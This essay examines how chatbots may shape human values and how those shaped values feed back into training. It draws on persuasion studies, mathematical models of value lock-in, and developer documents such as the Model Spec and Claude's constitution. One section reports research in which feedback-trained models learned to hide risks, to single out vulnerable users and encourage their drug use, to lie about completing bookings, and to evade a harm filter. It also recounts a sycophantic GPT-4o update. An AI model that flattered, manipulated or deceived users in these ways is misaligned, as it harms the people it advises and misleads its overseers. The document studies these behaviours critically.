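AI's most effective method of persuasion, which is to give people many factual claims, is more likely to change their beliefs about facts than their values. If a model persuades someone to oppose rent control by giving her 37 claims about housing, it has mainly changed what she thinks rent control does. She may still care just as much about poor tenants. Models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told to appeal to a listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy. So AI's measured power over political opinions may be a poor guide to its power over values.

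But these experiments could also miss a change in values. A user might still agree with every statement she agreed with before, but gradually care less about some of them. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the woman about cases she had never discussed with a chatbot, such as what a neighbor owes an uncle who raised him, or what her own children will owe her. If she gave the older person's claims less weight in all of these cases, and similar people who didn't use chatbots did not, the chatbot would probably have changed one of her values. The comparison would need to run for years, because people also change their minds about family duty when they have children or lose a parent.

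### Can users correct it themselves?

Skeptics can reply that personal conversation also lets users correct the influence. A user can ask a chatbot for evidence, tell it that it is wrong, or ask it to argue for the other side, which a viewer cannot do with a television program. A chatbot can also answer questions, so it avoids the complaint in the *Phaedrus* that written words cannot. The woman could ask for the strongest case that she owes her father more, and would probably get a good one within seconds.

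This is a real advantage, and the research on conspiracy theories suggests that people can change their minds when a chatbot challenges them. But users have to think of asking for the challenge. The woman has little reason to ask for the other side of an argument she has not noticed, and flattery gives users even less reason to look for it. Users in the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues rarely pushed back.

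People are also bad at noticing when they need to challenge a claim. In the 2026 persuasion study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The ability to challenge claims is less useful to listeners who cannot tell which ones to challenge. In the co-writing experiments, even telling people that an assistant was biased did not reduce its influence.

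Another problem is that a flatterer may give in when someone argues with it. If the woman says that she owes her father very little and the chatbot agrees, she might think she has won an argument when no one was defending the other side. A stubborn confessor or an irritated brother would be more useful to her. Developers can train models to hold their ground, as Anthropic has tried to do, but a model that never gave in would be harder to correct when it was wrong.

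Conversations with chatbots are private, unlike broadcasts, so a bias that affects millions of users may look to each of them like sensible advice about their own circumstances. If people need each other's help to notice a shared mistake, not knowing what chatbots have told others brings society closer to the point where no one can correct it. This is the best reason to think personal conversation makes AI's influence different in kind, and it holds even if chatbots are not unusually persuasive.

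Unlike confessions, chatbot conversations leave a record. Anthropic could study 1.5 million of them by computer without its researchers reading any one person's messages. A bishop could not have found out how often priests gave harsh advice about marriage. But companies can search for patterns across all their users, while most outside researchers depend on what companies choose to publish or on conversations they arrange themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues arranged their own, but the UK AI Security Institute, which supported their work, does not allow them to share most of the transcripts, partly to protect participants' privacy.

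Personal advice does not require this kind of secrecy. Companies could let independent researchers run similar searches, with the same protections for users, and compare what different models tell people about the same dilemma. More simply, the woman could show her brother the conversation.

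## Does it matter that the values AI shapes are used to train AI?

If the woman showed her brother the conversation about their father, he might talk her out of following the advice. But the conversation could also help train the next model, which will advise other people's daughters. Many critics think this makes AI different from older media. A book can also change its readers' values, but its text doesn't then change to suit those new values.

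### How human values return to a model

Ratings are the most direct way for people's values to enter training. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies pay annotators to judge answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls training on human feedback the basis for getting human values into AI. It adds that annotators follow a policy on what to prefer, so the company's standards partly replace their own. Users have no such policy, so when the woman gives a thumbs-up to an answer about boundaries, she applies whatever standard she holds that day.

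Ratings are a crude record of people's standards. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences. Models trained on such unreliable labels absorbed the errors, and the usual tests did not reveal the problem. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), developers usually train the model that predicts people's preferences on a fixed set of comparisons and then leave it unchanged. Changes in people's values therefore reach the model only when the developer collects new ratings. Most systems don't track how people's feedback changes over time, so a developer may be unable to tell whether ratings shifted because people reconsidered, rated carelessly or were influenced by an earlier model.

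Companies also watch what users do. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and later bought that company. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial because OpenAI's researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations than about usage. Usage can matter even if it never enters training directly, because OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and considers their behavior when choosing which model everyone gets.

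Published text, such as the woman's forum posts, is a slower route. Through it, the next AI can even learn a shift in values that never happened. In the model by Castro and colleagues, users' tastes don't change, but users often accept an AI's default to save effort. When the next AI learns from what they wrote, it underestimates how varied their tastes are, and users with unusual tastes have to work harder to get what they want. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". If everybody uses the AI and tastes fall within a limited range, everything people write eventually becomes the same. Some variety always survives if people can write without the AI, because the most unusual users do so and their work enters the next round of training.

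Developers also consult the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Liao, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for collecting principles from the public and training a model on them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the behavior of the company's models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of their disagreements. But OpenAI trains ChatGPT to follow the Model Spec, so any respondents who used ChatGPT may have agreed with the document partly because of what ChatGPT had told them.

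The written principles used to train AI can change as people's values do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company revises the Model Spec as it learns about users' preferences, and uses it for training, evaluation and governance. If users' values shift and OpenAI revises the document to match, it changes both what its models learn and how it tests them. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its authors. It is unclear how much those models contributed, but an AI that helps write such a document could affect its successors' standards without first changing any user's mind.

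### What critics claim is new

A developer who aims at alignment counts a model as successful if it acts in line with human values, so a model that changes those values also changes what counts as success. Critics say this leaves the developer no separate standard for judging the model. By contrast, if a newspaper makes its readers more interested in celebrities, it may sell more copies by printing more gossip, but an editor can still think it has become a worse newspaper.

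*Constructive Alignment* makes the related complaint that much research treats alignment as matching people's existing preferences, even though AI systems help shape them. The equations of Tomašev and colleagues, in their simple form without outside pressures, show why this is a problem for measurement.

Let h be the weight that people give to their own needs against a parent's claims, and a the weight that an AI's advice gives to them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, people move toward the AI by a fraction k of the gap between them, and the developer's training moves the AI toward people by a fraction m. The gap therefore shrinks by the factor (1 − k − m) in every round, and both sides settle at a weighted average of their starting points, h₀ and a₀:

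(m·h₀ + k·a₀)/(m + k)

The table compares a system that influences people weakly with one that influences them strongly. In both cases, people start at 0, the AI starts at 1, and m is 0.2.

| Influence on people (k) | Gap after 5 rounds | Final gap | Where both settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gap reaches zero in both cases, so a developer who uses it to measure misalignment cannot tell how far people moved. The measure is also misleading before the gap closes. After five rounds, the second system looks three times as well aligned as the first because it has changed its users more. A developer choosing between them at that point would choose the more influential one.

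### When people also learn from elsewhere

The example assumes that nothing except the AI affects people's values. In reality the woman also sees how her father is doing, argues with her brother and remembers how her mother looked after her grandmother. Suppose these experiences would lead people to a value x, and pull them toward it by a fraction e in each round:

h(t+1) = h(t) + k(a(t) − h(t)) + e(x − h(t))

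The AI's values now stop changing only when they match people's, and once they match, people's values stop changing only at x. Both therefore end at x, wherever they started. Even a weak outside pull toward x eventually outweighs a strong influence from the AI, because the AI keeps adjusting to people while x stays fixed.

Correction can take a long time. With k and m at 0.2, e at 0.05 and x at 0, people's value rises from 0 to 0.41 after six rounds and then slowly falls. It is still 0.24 after 30 rounds, when the gap between people and the AI is only 0.03. If developers released one new model a year, a generation would have cared for its parents by a standard that later experience corrected.

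The correction also depends on x staying outside the loop. If the woman's friends, her books and her brother start repeating what chatbots say, x will follow the AI too. The fixed point then disappears, and the values settle somewhere between their starting points, as they did in the simpler example. x is also not always a better standard, since experience of a cruel community could pull people toward cruelty.

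Developers can instead add something fixed on the AI's side. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which users pick their favorites from a model's outputs, the developer trains the next model on those favorites, and users' preferences drift toward what the new model typically produces. If all the training data come from users' picks, any type of output with a large enough lead at the start takes over completely. Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated preferences. When the preferences initially favored airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% within 20 rounds, and when they initially favored cats, the model shifted toward cats.

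When 90% of the training data in each round came from a fixed, balanced collection of images, the mix stayed nearly even whichever preference the researchers started with. Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough fixed data, the process reaches the same end point wherever it starts. But their proof uses a very conservative condition, which at the settings used for the images would allow only about one user-chosen image in ten billion. The reassuring result with 10% user-chosen images therefore rests on the experiment.

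Fixed training data and outside experience affect people's values differently. If the AI in the two-variable example were tied to an old collection of texts and people learned only from that AI, people would end up with the values in those texts. That would prevent runaway change by keeping people's values fixed in the past, which Tomašev and colleagues also consider a danger. Outside experience, however, can teach people things that nobody had written down when the texts were collected.

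### Training on approval

The example treats k as fixed, but training can change it. Training for approval rewards a system both for adjusting to people and for getting them to approve of what it already does.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test the effects of training on user feedback. They started with small models that had already been through safety training. In each round, other models played the users and gave feedback, which the researchers used to train the next version. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting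 is unrealistic, but it shows that training for approval can make a model more influential.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do things like take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from what it knew about them, and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

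The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples helped little in the therapy setting, even when they made up most of the training data. In a third setting, where the chatbot could not complete a booking, it learned to lie and say it had. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual.

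Williams and colleagues chose situations in which manipulation would be rewarded, and all their users were simulated. These users did not return in later rounds with values that earlier conversations had changed. The study is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people, but it doesn't show a model changing people's values and then being trained on the changed values.

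OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training signals, and it thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

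Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. Its most vocal users complained immediately, and one got the chatbot to say that a café for soggy cereal had potential.

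Ratings and usage had both favored a model that OpenAI later thought was bad for its users. But there is no sign that GPT-4o had first taught people to like flattery, which they enjoyed long before chatbots existed. The episode mainly shows that clicks record momentary preferences better than values. Users who disliked flattery also got the update withdrawn within days. The correction was incomplete, since OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have found too flattering.

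What happened next looks more like a full loop. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer and that it validated users less, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality, and Turley was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. If using GPT-4o had led those users to expect warmth, they judged GPT-5 by a standard GPT-4o had helped form, and OpenAI changed its product to suit them. But they may have liked warm chatbots all along, and what someone likes in a chatbot is very different from what she thinks she owes her father.

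### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues offer the strongest argument that training AI on people's views makes a difference. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI each make noisy measurements of the same unknown quantity and try to estimate it. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from that overconfidence.

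With N − 1 people, the whole group becomes certain of a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, the system crosses the threshold if both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. If λ₁ is zero, the threshold can't be reached, so in this model an AI that advises people without learning from their beliefs can't lock them into an error.

This result is important for the critic, but it has limits. The mistake comes from double counting, so people who knew that the AI was repeating their own views could discount what it told them. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust each source less as a group grows, so having millions of users does not guarantee lock-in. The quantity in the model has a true value, but there may be no true answer to how much weight a daughter should give her own needs. The general theorem also isn't specific to AI,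 since it would apply equally to villagers who trusted each other's gossip too much, or to a newspaper that printed its readers' opinions back to them as news.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the copies' views. On all four topics tested, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged on an extreme view. But the researchers had instructed the copies to trust the authority and update their beliefs, and people may be less willing to change their minds.

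Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that Bhatia and colleagues also used, which covers about a year and more than 160,000 users. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages were, looking mainly at concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, such messages became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three switches to a newer model version that they could examine. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for many other differences. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (P = 0.07).

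This is weak evidence for the loop. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why variety fell when versions changed. A new version may be better at some tasks, and people will then bring it those tasks more often. The messages also show what people asked about, not what they valued, and a person can ask about fewer moral topics without changing her mind on any of them. Most importantly, nobody traced a change in users' values into the training of a later model. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes a similar point about behavior. It says that the loop in which AI makes people's output more alike and that output then trains AI is unstudied, and it calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown".

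### Circulation, ratings and clicks

Skeptics reply that media companies have always adjusted to audiences they had already influenced. Newspaper editors printed more of what sold, and television networks canceled programs that too few people watched. At the Brazilian network Globo, for example, writers were still working on a soap opera while it was on the air and could change the plot if ratings fell. Globo's soap operas seem to have made small families more respectable. Women whose views had changed in this way then helped decide which stories Globo told next by watching or switching off.

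Recommender systems are an even closer parallel. Williams and colleagues note that companies already release them, collect users' reactions and retrain them. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that a recommender can have an incentive to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. In a simulation that Castro and colleagues cite, training a recommender on choices influenced by earlier recommendations made users behave more alike. This kind of loop was in use long before ChatGPT, and Pedreschi and colleagues make it central to their account of co-evolution.

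Critics can answer that ratings and clicks measure business success. In 1971 the American network CBS canceled several rural comedies that still had large audiences, because advertisers wanted younger viewers in cities. CBS did not claim that the programs it kept were in line with human values.

That answer works for commercial television but not for broadcasting in general. American stations had to serve the public interest as a condition of their licenses. From 1971 until the 1980s, federal regulators expected them to interview local leaders and residents about their community's problems and to broadcast programs about those problems. By then most residents had watched television for years, and it had presumably influenced what they saw as a problem. So their values helped define what counted as good broadcasting, not just what was profitable. People were therefore already defining a medium's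 success by values it had influenced before AI alignment existed.

### What is still new

A language model trained on people's preferences follows its audience more closely than a television show does. When her ratings fell, a Globo writer had to decide for herself what had gone wrong, and she had views about families that did not come from the ratings. Preference training relies on so many small judgments that nobody could consider each one. Recommender systems also learn this way, but they mostly choose among things that people have made, whereas a language model writes the advice itself. But people still decide which signals to use. For example, OpenAI's managers could have listened to the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong.

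A more important difference is that people may take a model's agreement with human values as a reason to trust it and give it more responsibility, whereas nobody took a newspaper's high circulation as proof that its morals were sound. In the two-variable example, the AI and its users always end up agreeing, whatever either believed at the start. Their agreement therefore does not show that the AI has come to respect what people cared about before they used it.

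Training AI on values that AI has shaped matters more if AI systems act for people as well as advise them. A newspaper can repeat its readers' impatience with old people, but a reader still has to decide how to care for her father. An AI system that arranges his care could act on that impatience by choosing the cheaper nursing home, and tests of the system might show that it was doing what people now wanted.

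Developers could fix much of this by tracking the values of users and non-users from before a model's release, and reporting both the gap and how far people had moved. In the example, that would distinguish the system that moved people by 0.2 from the one that moved them by 0.5. It would not show which system had done more harm, because people who moved further may have learned more.

The loop could also do good with explainability, which people came to value partly because machine-learning systems were opaque. Suppose a developer trains its next model on users' ratings of how well it explains itself. A value that AI helped to form then shapes the new model through training, and people judge the model by it. It would be strange for the developer to ignore the demand for explanations just because AI had prompted it.

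## Could AI leave human values alone?

Anyone who thinks value co-evolution is wrong in itself has a reason to stop it. Developers could end it by preventing their models from learning from people, but this would not protect anyone's values. The woman's chatbot would still advise her about her father, and in thirty years it would be giving other daughters the same advice.

The other way would be to stop models from influencing people, but a chatbot can hardly answer her question without affecting how she thinks about it. If it tells her to do whatever she feels comfortable with, it suggests that her comfort is what matters. If it refuses to answer, she will ask a friend or a forum, and their answers will influence her instead.

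If some influence is unavoidable, developers can't use an objection to the loop as such to decide which influence to prefer. "Leave people's values alone" is also unclear, since it could mean keeping values as they are or letting them change as they would have without AI.

### Keeping values as they are

An AI that held people's values in place would block good changes as well as bad ones. By Ammann's test, a man who patiently teaches himself to love jazz changes his values legitimately. She warns that AI could prevent such changes, as well as cause illegitimate ones. She argues that a society restricts people's freedom if it systematically keeps them from pursuits that might change what they value. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should act on their present views but protect their ability to revise them.

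AI could block such changes without anyone intending it. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. A school that judges its students by their grades may pay less attention to curiosity, which grades measure poorly, and so be less likely to notice if it declines.

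Ammann's example from AI is a company that uses a model to screen job applications. A human recruiter might read an unusual application and realize that the company has been looking for the wrong kind of person. A model that applies the company's existing criteria more strictly will reject that application, and the company will never learn what it missed. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on what a user already likes may never suggest one that would change his tastes. Ammann doesn't claim that measures always narrow people's attention. A company could reduce the problem by having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications.

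Someone might object that people want to revise only their views about how to act on their most basic values, not the values themselves. A person who values kindness may change her mind about prisons, but she would not want to stop valuing kindness. However, people can be wrong about which of their values are basic. Many husbands in 1850 would have considered a wife's obedience basic, and an AI that protected whatever its users considered basic would have protected that.

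### How an assistant could hold its user back

The model by Tomašev and colleagues shows how an assistant could slow changes in values by serving its user faithfully. At each step, four things change the user's values V:

V(t+1) = V(t) + exploration + social pull + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

Four influences change the user's values. Exploration adds a small random change. Social pull draws her toward the average values of the people she is connected to. The assistant draws her toward M, its model of her values, with strength α. Learning from experience draws her toward E, the values that would serve her best in present conditions, at rate w. E can drift gradually, as when a population ages, or jump after a crisis or a technical breakthrough.

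As in the simpler version of the model, the assistant's estimate of the user's values, M, moves toward her actual values, V, by a fraction λ of the gap at each step. This assistant has no values of its own to promote, but it learned M from her past behavior, so it pulls her toward the values she used to have.

Suppose there is no exploration or social pull, and E moves a distance v at every step. In the two-variable example with a fixed outside standard, people and the AI both reached that standard in the end. Here the standard keeps moving, so they follow it at a distance. Once that distance has settled, E, V and M all move by v at each step. For the assistant, this means that λ(V − M) = v, so

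V − M = v/λ

For the user, it means that w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v. Substituting v/λ for V − M gives her lag:

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same lag from a continuous version of the equations and write it as (α + λ)v/(λw).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without AI lags behind E by 0.1. If she has an assistant with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, she lags by 0.4, and the assistant's model of her lags behind E by 0.5. If the assistant updated three times as fast, her lag would be 0.2. If it stopped updating, her values would move at a quarter of the speed of E, and she would fall further behind at every step. So in this model, stopping AI from learning would end co-evolution but make AI's influence worse.

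The gap between the user and her assistant is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α, the strength of the assistant's pull on her. In the example, the gap is 0.1 whether that pull is strong or very weak, so she can't judge how much the assistant is holding her back by how well it matches her. The model also assumes that people use an assistant less when it matches them badly, but at the paper's default setting, she still relies on it 95% of the time when the gap is 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

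They also prove that, under steady drift, the combined error of user and assistant grows with α, so the best amount of influence is none. This follows largely from their model's setup, in which the assistant can only pull the user toward her own past. A real chatbot could tell the woman about a new treatment for her father or a benefit she can claim, which would help her learn from her situation and so raise w in the model.

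An assistant could also lower w by filtering what its user learns about the world. In an extension of the model, the user sees a blend of her real situation and her assistant's outdated picture of what that situation calls for. If the blend is half and half, her lag in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The woman might be in this position if she learned how her father was doing mostly from an assistant's summaries of the nursing home's emails, and the assistant left out whatever it predicted she wouldn't care about.

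### Slow or stuck?

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants whose values varied along 60 dimensions. Users whose assistants influenced their values more strongly did worse under steady drift and took longer to recover from sudden shocks. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

In one 150-step simulation, a very large shock came at step 30. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new E and kept using their assistants heavily. The paper describes them as trapped.

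"Trapped" may be too strong, because these users' values do respond to new circumstances, though slowly. In value lock-in they would not respond at all. The paper's appendix proves that the effects of a temporary shock always fade in the basic model, for any positive settings. With the other settings at their defaults, half of the gap would close in about 14 steps with no AI influence, 25 steps at α = 0.1 and 80 steps at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, more than a third of the gap would remain when the simulation ended, but it would still be shrinking.

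Slowness could still do a lot of harm if each step is long. But a step could be a day or a year, and Tomašev and colleagues did not estimate α, λ or w from real people. The model gives us a reason to expect that an assistant built around a user's past will slow her down, but we can't tell from it whether she would notice.

### Who decides what people should adapt to?

The model's most questionable assumption is that people's values ought to move toward E. If employers begin to expect everyone to work in the evenings, people who care less about their parents will find life easier, so E moves toward caring less. If the woman keeps visiting her father, she is maladapted by the model's standard. By the same standard, so is someone who refuses to inform on his neighbors under a government that rewards informers.

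Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. They add that an assistant tied to its user's older values might protect her from some harmful changes. We therefore can't tell from the equations whether a lag of 0.4 is a loss or a safeguard.

This is also a problem for their remedy, in which the assistant pulls less and updates faster when its user is far from E. The assistant would need to know which values would serve her best, and the paper accepts that a real system would need a substitute for that knowledge. Developers could use her satisfaction, but the assistant may have shaped it. If they used their own judgment instead, they would be deciding what she should value.

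Developers could instead make the assistant update quickly at all times, which requires no view about where her values should go. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could make the assistant swing back and forth. The assistant might also follow her moods. If she came home angry with her father one evening, it would treat her anger as her new view of what she owed him.

E may also depend on people's values. In another extension, laws and institutions gradually adjust to what people value, so when people change slowly, the conditions they are adapting to also change more slowly. With the numbers used above and institutions that adjust at a rate of 0.1, society would change half as fast as the outside pressures if there were no AI, and a fifth as fast as those pressures with AI. The assistants would then partly shape the standard for good adaptation.

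### Staying neutral

Perhaps an AI could let people change as they would have changed without it. This idea needs a definition of influence, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually model an AI's choices with a single reward function, which scores each result by how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues let the scores change with the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can affect. They define an AI as influencing someone if it changes how her preferences are likely to develop, compared with doing nothing.

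One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he scores this at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives +100 each time it shows him more. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, but the converted Bob would want it to always show them.

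Suppose the AI instead plays Bob jazz, which he hates on the first evening and loves from then on. The numbers are the same as before, but many people would now side with the later Bob, which is a reason against considering only the original Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify which preferences an AI should serve.

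They compare eight objectives that a developer might give an AI. In the table, "inaction" means that the AI does nothing.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the person approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or serve them after the person has dropped them |
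| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without AI | Gives up on improvements AI could help with, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Can reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
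| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these resemble current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks as they happen come close to real-time reward. Preference training comes close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

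An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can still change what that person wants, even though it would seem to gain nothing by changing preferences it will ignore. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him, he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. Although its encouragement has changed what he wants, the assistant keeps encouraging him to write because it still serves his original ambition.

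Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, an AI may act only if its behavior would be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the options that pass, it must choose one where any alternative that is better according to some of these sets of preferences is worse according to others. This rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects.

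But the rule gives a veto to every self the person could become, including those that only manipulation would produce. Advice that helped the woman divide her time sensibly would have to satisfy a possible self who thought she owed her father nothing, and another who thought she should give up her job for him. *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues admit this is the rule's main weakness, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

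The examples are tiny, and they prove only that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail with real people. On the other hand, the analysis assumes that developers know all of a person's possible preferences and how those preferences would change, so real developers would find the problem harder.

Even inaction is hard to define for a chatbot. If the woman's chatbot says nothing tonight, her brother is still talking to his, and her friends' chatbots have already influenced their views. Her values may also have developed badly without AI. *Constructive Alignment* points out that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's present path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

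Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They note that people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A good friend might encourage Derek to write for a year and then ask whether he was enjoying it.

### Guiding the change

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should govern it. It proposes that an AI try to improve a person's well-being subject to five conditions. One of them, bounded influence, limits the size and speed of changes, as discussed earlier under legitimacy.

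Inner coherence means limited conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. For example, a man may work long hours to support his family and find that the work keeps him away from them. An assistant could help him find a job that supports his family and leaves him time with them. It could also reduce the conflict by getting him to care less about his family, much as cults can create coherence by weakening their members' other commitments. A measure of conflict between his goals and values would improve in either case.

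Epistemic integrity requires that the AI not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. This would rule out many ways of converting Bob, since conspiracy theories are usually false. It would do little about the woman's case if everything her chatbot told her about carers and nursing homes was true. By design, the condition does not cover moral disagreement.

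Empowerment under uncertainty applies when the AI knows little about what someone wants. The AI should then favor actions that keep the person's options open, including the ability to form different values later. If the woman is undecided, an assistant might suggest that her father try a nursing home for a month before she sells his house.

The remaining condition, reflective endorsement, is the most open to the charge of circularity. It requires that the person, looking back at the end of some period, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. In the formal version, she judges by her preferences at the end, which the AI may have shaped. The converted Bob would easily meet this condition. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in final reward.

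However, under Final reward, an AI pursues the person's eventual approval, whereas *Constructive Alignment* uses that approval only to exclude some of the AI's options. An AI that only needs enough approval to be allowed to act has less reason to manufacture it than one that aims at approval, though it might still manufacture some if it would otherwise fall short. *Constructive Alignment*'s other conditions also apply, so Bob's endorsement would not excuse an AI that had misled him or changed him too quickly.

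Also requiring endorsement from earlier selves would protect the original Bob, but the earlier values might be the worse ones, as with Christman's test. If every possible self must give its endorsement, the condition becomes ParetoUD and permits very little.

A better fix would let the later self decide but have her look back at several points along the way. *Constructive Alignment* mentions this as an alternative to a single review at the end. The safeguards that make approval better evidence would also help, such as standards written down in advance and the opinions of people who haven't used the chatbot.

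Even then, a slow change could meet all five conditions. Suppose that over two years the woman comes to give her own needs somewhat more weight, believes nothing false, keeps her options open and is content when she looks back. Critics of the loop would still object, though *Constructive Alignment* gives them no grounds to. But it doesn't claim that its conditions are the only correct ones, and it leaves others to choose the thresholds and the comparison baseline.

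### What developers tell their models

Developers have already made some of these choices. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it lets people see which of Claude's behaviors are intended. Askell and colleagues use the constitution to ask Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They say Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it.

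The "would endorse" test differs from the one in *Constructive Alignment* because it refers to a judgment the person may never make, so an AI can't pass simply by winning her approval. But Claude has to guess what she would endorse, and its guess depends on its training. If earlier models have influenced the text and ratings used in that training, the same circularity affects Claude's idea of what a reflective person would think.

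Askell and colleagues offer Claude a partly independent guide in what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralizing as disrespectful, and they did so long before chatbots existed. This helps Claude decide how to treat the woman, but it doesn't settle what she owes her father, because Confucian scholars and modern therapists have learned quite different things about that.

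The January 2026 edition of the constitution also tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person's nudging would.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on neutrality. The February 2025 version forbids models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or omitted viewpoints. On most moral questions, it asks models to give relevant context, such as laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, without taking a side, but they should call violations of fundamental human rights wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which brought the two companies' rules closer together.

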